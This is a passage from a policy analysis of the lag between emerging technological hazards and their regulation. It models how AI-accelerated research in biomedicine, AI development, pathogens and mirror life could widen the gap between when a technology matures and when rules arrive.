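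- Observational lag is the time before officials can reliably see where companies use the machines and which tasks they take over. Its indicators include how often companies report, how late the reports arrive (reporting latency) and what share of machines they cover.
- Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, or institutional response time.
- Distributive lag is the time from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the people affected.

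A response counts as substantive if it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, starts a funded programme or provides material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count.

Existing statistics are too coarse for this. In 2024 factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, but that figure doesn't show which tasks the robots took over. If a warehouse kept all its staff while robots took over moving goods, employment figures would show no change. Liu therefore wants large users to report the machines' operating hours and the hours people work on each type of task. A review might begin automatically if machine hours rose by more than 20 per cent in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10 per cent. Liu offers these thresholds as illustrations and has not tested them.

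Separating the first two parts would be useful well beyond robotics. Journalists exposed DeepNude within days, so almost all of the seven years before the nudification ban was institutional lag, and better monitoring would hardly have helped. It would have helped a great deal with lead in petrol, where the observational lag was much longer.

The definition of a response is too broad for comparing binding rules, because opening a formal review would end the institutional lag even if no rule followed. OSHA took 19 years to produce its scaffolding standard, but under this definition the lag could have ended near the start of that period. Recording the start of the review and the date of the binding rule separately would solve the problem.

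Regular reports on deployment would also show how fast the technology was spreading. Researchers would then have a lag and a maturation time for each industry, which they need to test the two hypotheses. However, companies might manipulate the figures, and no country yet collects them in this form.

### Why an unfinished case can't settle the question

Nobody can calculate the technical gap for AI yet, because nobody knows its maturation time. The Commission gained its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models 3.7 years after ChatGPT's release. If such models mature at the end of 2026, the gap is about 0.9, and that power came near the end of their development. If they mature in 2030, the gap is about 0.5, and it came about halfway through. If they mature in 2050, the gap is about 0.13, and it came close to the beginning.

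The lags may also change. The EU has moved the high-risk dates once and could move them again. The autonomous weapons talks may produce a binding protocol in 2028, a voluntary code or nothing. Leaving out any hazard that has no rule yet would bias the comparison, but recording a 13-year lag for autonomous weapons would understate a delay that is still growing.

Early regulation could also change the maturation time. If the threat of another export order makes companies release models more slowly, AI will take longer to spread, and the technical gap will be smaller even if no rule is adopted sooner. Even if every date were known, AI would add only one technology, or a handful of related ones, to a comparison that needs more than thirty technologies.

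## Forecasts: what AI-accelerated discovery would do to the lag for other hazards

AI may make other hazards appear sooner by speeding up the research behind them. Whether regulation keeps up depends on how much faster each field moves and how much of the regulatory lag is a fixed number of years.

### The case for a century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its forecast of a century of progress in under ten years on the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote the paper in March 2025, AI models of a given ability were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year, and the computing power available to run them was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of "AI researchers" grow 25-fold a year. This growth makes little difference to total research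 effort while AI does a small share of the work. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match the combined effort of human researchers within two decades, and perhaps within one. After that, total effort would grow at close to AI's rate.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easy discoveries run out and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another. In an economic model with both effects, making a century of progress in a decade requires effort to grow an estimated 600-fold, or to nearly double each year. Allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment raises the estimate to 10,000-fold. In a conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, which over the decade is still about a thousand times the growth required by the higher estimate.

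Other AI researchers have been less sure about the timing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which researchers estimated the chance that technological progress worldwide would become dramatically faster after AI could outperform people at every task. The median estimate was 20 per cent within two years of that point and 80 per cent within thirty. Institutions would have far more time to adapt if the acceleration took thirty years instead of two.

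A tenfold speed-up in overall progress could be uneven across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that because overall progress is an average, fields such as mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth of it even if medicine stood still. That helps their case for rapid progress, but it makes the average a poor guide for a regulator, who needs to know the speed-up for one particular hazard.

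### Where the fixed-time hypothesis comes in

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that human thought and institutional schedules will not speed up nearly as much as technology, and argue that a compressed century would therefore be hard to govern. They conclude that a technological explosion would intensify the pacing problem "tenfold".

That figure assumes the fixed-time hypothesis. In the simple model, a k-fold speed-up multiplies the technical gap by 1 + (k − 1)s, where s is the share of the lag that is fixed. A tenfold speed-up makes the gap ten times as large only if s is 1. In the earlier mixed example, where s was 0.375, the gap becomes 4.4 times as large. If only formal procedure were fixed, and it made up 6 to 25 per cent of the lag, as in the typical cases, the gap would become 1.5 to 3.3 times as large.

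The examples in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* give the premise mixed support. As an example of a rigid schedule, the paper cites the first American approval of a COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA's advisers met almost a month after Pfizer and BioNTech announced their trial results, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. The delay mattered in a pandemic, but it lasted only weeks, and the FDA could have given notice before the results came in. Such a delay, like the legal waiting periods in American rulemaking, explains very little of a lag that lasts years.

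Terms of office are better evidence for a fixed lag, since they last years and technology doesn't shorten them. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that treaties can take years to negotiate and that superintelligent AI would not necessarily speed them up much. They expected major new agreements on the use of space by around 2027. That may have been too optimistic, because in 2026 members of the UN's space committee were still collecting one another's voluntary standards on debris.

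The Cuban missile crisis, another of their examples, gives some support to both hypotheses. In their compressed century it lasts 31 hours, and they quote Robert Kennedy's view that a decision made within a day would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". In reality, the crisis helped revive talks on nuclear testing, and the superpowers signed the partial test ban about nine months later. If technology had moved ten times faster, the alarm would have come sooner, as the technical-pace hypothesis predicts. But nine months of diplomacy would then have spanned nearly eight years of technical change, so the test ban would have arrived alongside the missiles of 1970, the first to carry several independently aimed warheads.

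### Which stages of research AI shortens

AI shortens some stages of research much more than others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that each field's speed-up will depend on how easily researchers can check whether an idea works, so formal and theoretical fields will probably gain most at first. A computer can test a new algorithm immediately, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

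Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, put figures on this for biomedicine. Drawing on speed-ups reported in 16 publications, they estimated that current AI could make research tasks about twice as fast. More advanced AI might speed up mental work 100-fold and laboratory work 25-fold. They then added the waiting that biology imposes:

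total time = compressible time / speed-up + non-compressible time

The formula has the same form as the governance-lag formula. Its worked example is a three-year project with 24 months of mental work, nine months of laboratory work that AI could shorten, and three months of waiting that AI could not shorten.

| Help from AI | Length of project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 months | 1 |
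| Mental and laboratory work both twice as fast | 19.5 months | 1.8 |
| Mental work 100 times as fast, laboratory work unchanged | 12.2 months | 3 |
| Mental work 100 times as fast, laboratory work 25 times | 3.6 months | 10 |

Even with the most powerful AI in the table, the project speeds up only tenfold, and waiting for biological processes takes up 83 per cent of the remaining time. Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted eight senior biomedical researchers, nearly all of whom thought the highest figures, a 100-fold speed-up in designing experiments and a 25-fold speed-up in running them, were overestimates. One said that taking blood samples from 200 people "simply" needs a certain amount of time.

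The development of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has had both fast and slow stages. According to its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), AI identified the drug's biological target and helped design the molecule. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that it took 18 months to go from discovery to a candidate ready for preclinical testing, instead of the usual five or six years. Insilico announced the start of the Phase 3 trial, the last large test before approval, in July 2026 and planned to enrol the first patient by September. Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) calls the trial's design "surprisingly traditional". In the trial, 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for a year. The company plans to enrol the last patient in November 2028, report results in December 2029, apply for approval in March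 2030 and receive it that September.

Recruiting patients takes 26 months of those four years, treating the last patient recruited takes 12, and the regulator's review takes six. AI could shorten recruitment by searching medical records for suitable patients, a use that *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* discusses. AI couldn't shorten the year of treatment without changing what the trial measures.

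Drug companies run Phase 3 trials because regulators demand proof that a medicine is safe and works. Most hazards face no such requirement, and nobody who wants to cause harm needs that proof. Someone designing a pathogen could therefore skip the slowest stages of medical research, while the developers of a vaccine against it could skip very few. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the release of the virus's genome, but the vaccine did not reach the American public until that December, even with emergency procedures. AI might speed up the design of a weapon and its remedy equally and still leave the remedy much further behind.

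### Evidence from AI research itself

The best current measurement of how much AI speeds up research comes from AI companies. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

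A twofold speed-up at one AI company is weak evidence about k for pathogens or drones. AI researchers test their ideas by running programs, often get a clear score, and harm nobody if an idea fails. Few other fields have such quick and cheap feedback. The company also has an unusual amount of computing power and staff who know the tools well, so even other software firms might gain less.

AI research has bottlenecks too. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, explains that making coding much faster raises total research output by far less. If coding takes half of a team's time and nobody can speed up the other half, even instant coding can at most double the team's output.

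### The case that deployment can't run far ahead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people and institutions limit how fast any technology spreads. Companies have to redesign their products and routines around a new tool, and workers have to learn when to trust it. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had done little for factory productivity, because owners first had to rebuild their factories around it. The spread of generative AI also looks slower when measured by hours of use. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used it, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

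AI spreads even more slowly where errors are dangerous, partly because of regulators such as the FDA. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much companies could expand each round of road testing. Narayanan and Kapoor also see "hard limits" on how quickly AI could learn from experiments on people, because societies will not, and should not, let such experiments grow rapidly.

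If they are right, part of a technology's maturation time depends on the same slow institutions as its rules do. Faster invention would then shorten maturation much less than k implies, and the technical gap would grow less. This is a good argument for technologies that cause harm through wide use in workplaces, in hospitals or on roads, and it fits their observation that regulators have not yet faced rapid adoption of AI in high-stakes tasks.

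The argument has weaknesses even there. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulation is too slow at the present rate of change, citing social media, where the harm is hard to trace to a product. Some consumer uses also need no reorganisation. People made sexualised images with Grok, which was already built into a social network they were on. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress.

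### Hazards that need no mass adoption

A single person could cause a catastrophe with an engineered pathogen, so slow adoption offers no protection against that threat. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, writing that an attacker does not have to go through slow organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders.

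To carry out a biological attack, an attacker still has to obtain materials, get access to special equipment and have practical skill that written instructions don't convey. Governments can act at these points by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and they cover methods nobody has thought of yet, provided those methods depend on the same supplies.

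These obstacles are probably the best reason to expect a lower k for pathogens than for mathematics, but they could weaken as technology improves. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress to make gene synthesis cheaper and to reduce the expertise needed to make a bioweapon. Screening and tracking also need rules of their own, money, and cooperation between agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that decades of accumulating procedure have weakened the American government's ability to do this kind of work, so their alternative to drastic controls depends on institutions they consider slow.

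Manufacturing would limit other hazards on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list. They estimate that a single large aircraft hangar could hold one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth, but somebody would have to manufacture billions of them. Far larger nuclear arsenals would also require far more industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that capable robots could eventually let industrial output double every few years or even months, but people would have to help build the first ones. AI would therefore speed up the design of these weapons long before it sped up their production, and other governments could notice the large factories needed to make them.

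### Whether institutions can speed up too

The gap grows less if officials also work faster, and several American agencies have tried to use AI for this. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes agencies developing tools to sort public comments on proposed rules. The Treasury has reported a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents to rescind them. In 2025 DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, proposed using a language model to help rescind half of all federal regulations.

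The Transportation Department has had the most ambitious plan for writing new rules with AI. According to ProPublica, a presenter told more than 100 of its employees in December 2025 that Google's Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. Ascher's (2026) *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* quotes the department's general counsel as saying of a draft that "it shouldn't take you more than 20 minutes". Particle News' *Trump Administration Moves to Use Google's Gemini to Draft Transportation Rules*, a summary of ProPublica's reporting, adds that the department aimed to send proposals to the White House for review within about 30 days. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that was still unpublished.

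Gemini produced a proposed rule within minutes at the December demonstration, but its output often lacked content that the law requires, according to Auto Connected Car News' *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026). None of these accounts describes a final rule that has taken effect sooner because of AI.

Drafting is also a small part of the work. OSHA took an average of 7.8 years to issue a standard. If one of those years went to writing and AI eliminated it, the process would still take 6.8 years. AI could help more by analysing the evidence. But opponents can use the same tools to submit more and longer comments, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency fails to answer the important ones.

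Delays that consist mostly of waiting might shrink a great deal. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review of scientific papers took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours per round. The researchers they consulted thought large speed-ups were more plausible for ethics approval and publication than for experiments. Government files also spend time waiting for officials, so AI could save more time than the share of the writing it does would suggest, as long as officials are willing to decide sooner.

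Consultation, bargaining, ratification and litigation will be harder to shorten. People need time to find out about a proposal and object to it, so a one-day comment period would defeat its purpose. Each government decides for itself when to ratify a treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI diplomats could find deals that human negotiators miss. These systems could compare both sides' secrets, report only the agreed terms and delete the rest. That might help where distrust is the obstacle, but it would have done little to change the Soviet Union's refusal to limit weapons in space before 1963, because that refusal came from a disagreement over missile bases.

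AI could also speed up the removal of rules. Two of the American uses described above are for this purpose, and an agency that can rescind a regulation quickly may bring back the lag between a hazard and its regulation.

### Rules made before the capability exists

Governments could avoid the problem by acting before a hazard is possible, and mirror life is a current test of whether they can. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but natural life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop it. The predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail.

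In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria in *Science*, in a paper that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite. The scientists estimated that making a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. They recommended against permitting research aimed at creating one, but would leave researchers free to study individual mirror molecules, some of which may make useful drugs.

No industry depends on mirror bacteria, and the objection to them is easy to explain. The same was true of human cloning, which governments were quick to ban. Funders can also refuse to pay for the work without waiting for a law, as NIH did with risky recombinant DNA experiments in 1976. A binding rule would still have to define when research on mirror molecules becomes an attempt to build a cell, and apply in every country with suitable laboratories.

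Suppose that the capability would have arrived in December 2034 at the old pace, and that governments need six years from the warning to make a binding rule. The rule would then come in December 2030, four years before the capability. Now suppose that research speeds up from December 2026, when eight years of work remain at the old pace.

| Speed-up from December 2026 | Capability arrives | Rule in December 2030 is |
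|---|---|---|
| None | December 2034 | 4 years early |
| Twofold | December 2030 | Just in time |
| Fivefold | Mid-2028 | 2.4 years late |
| Tenfold | Autumn 2027 | 3.2 years late |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic about mirror life, since building a cell requires a lot of laboratory work. But they show how faster research shortens the notice that any warning gives. Ten years' notice at the old pace becomes two if research moves five times faster. Scientists would have to recognise dangers at a much earlier technical stage to give lawmakers as much time, although AI might help them do that.

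Governments could avoid this lag by agreeing on a rule in advance and tying it to a technical milestone. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose such agreements for space, where limits on claiming resources might begin only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. The lawmaking would still take years, but it would happen early, and the rule would take effect whenever the technology reached the milestone. A conditional rule would therefore make the technical-pace hypothesis true by design. It would work only if somebody could reliably tell when the milestone had been reached, which is easier for satellites and mines than for work inside a laboratory.

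### The gap at two, five and ten times the old pace

We can estimate how much these considerations matter by applying two speed-ups to the model's mixed example. That example started with 20 years of maturation and a 16-year lag, of which six years were fixed, giving a technical gap of 0.8. A twofold speed-up is close to what Hebenstreit and colleagues expect from current AI and to METR's estimate for one company. A tenfold speed-up matches both their most optimistic case and the century-in-a-decade scenario.

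The table compares three situations. In the first, AI shortens every part of maturation equally and officials work at their old pace. In the second, four of the 20 years go to trials or construction that AI can't shorten. In the third, AI again shortens every part of maturation, and officials work twice as fast. Each entry gives the technical gap, with the lag in brackets.

| Speed-up | All stages speed up | Four years can't be shortened | Officials work twice as fast |
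|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.10 (11 years) | 1.00 (12 years) | 0.80 (8 years) |
| Fivefold | 2.00 (8 years) | 1.33 (9.6 years) | 1.25 (5 years) |
| Tenfold | 3.50 (7 years) | 1.57 (8.8 years) | 2.00 (4 years) |

The lag falls in every case, but when discovery runs at five or ten times its old pace, the rule always arrives after the technology has matured. At a tenfold speed-up, four years of unavoidable trials or construction limit the gap more than doubling the speed of government does. Hazards that depend on large factories are therefore less worrying on this measure than those that someone can design and test on a computer. Pathogens fall in between, depending on how much laboratory work AI and robots can take over.

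The assumed six years for the fixed part of the lag affects the gap as much as the speed-up does. If governments needed only two years, as China did after He Jiankui's announcement, the gap would be 0.7 at twice the old pace, 1.0 at five times and 1.5 at ten times. If they needed ten years, as they might for a difficult treaty, the gap would be 1.5, 3.0 and 5.5 at the same speeds.

All these figures assume that legislators can keep up with new hazards, which may be the least realistic assumption. In the earlier queue example, a legislature could deal with one hazard a year, and one arrived every two years. If faster discovery doubled the rate of arrival, the legislature would have no spare capacity, and the queue would tend to keep growing. To hold the average wait at two years, it would have to deal with 1.5 hazards a year after a twofold speed-up, three after a fivefold one and 5.5 after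 a tenfold one. A government could therefore face a growing backlog if other fields reached the speed-up METR has already measured in AI research.
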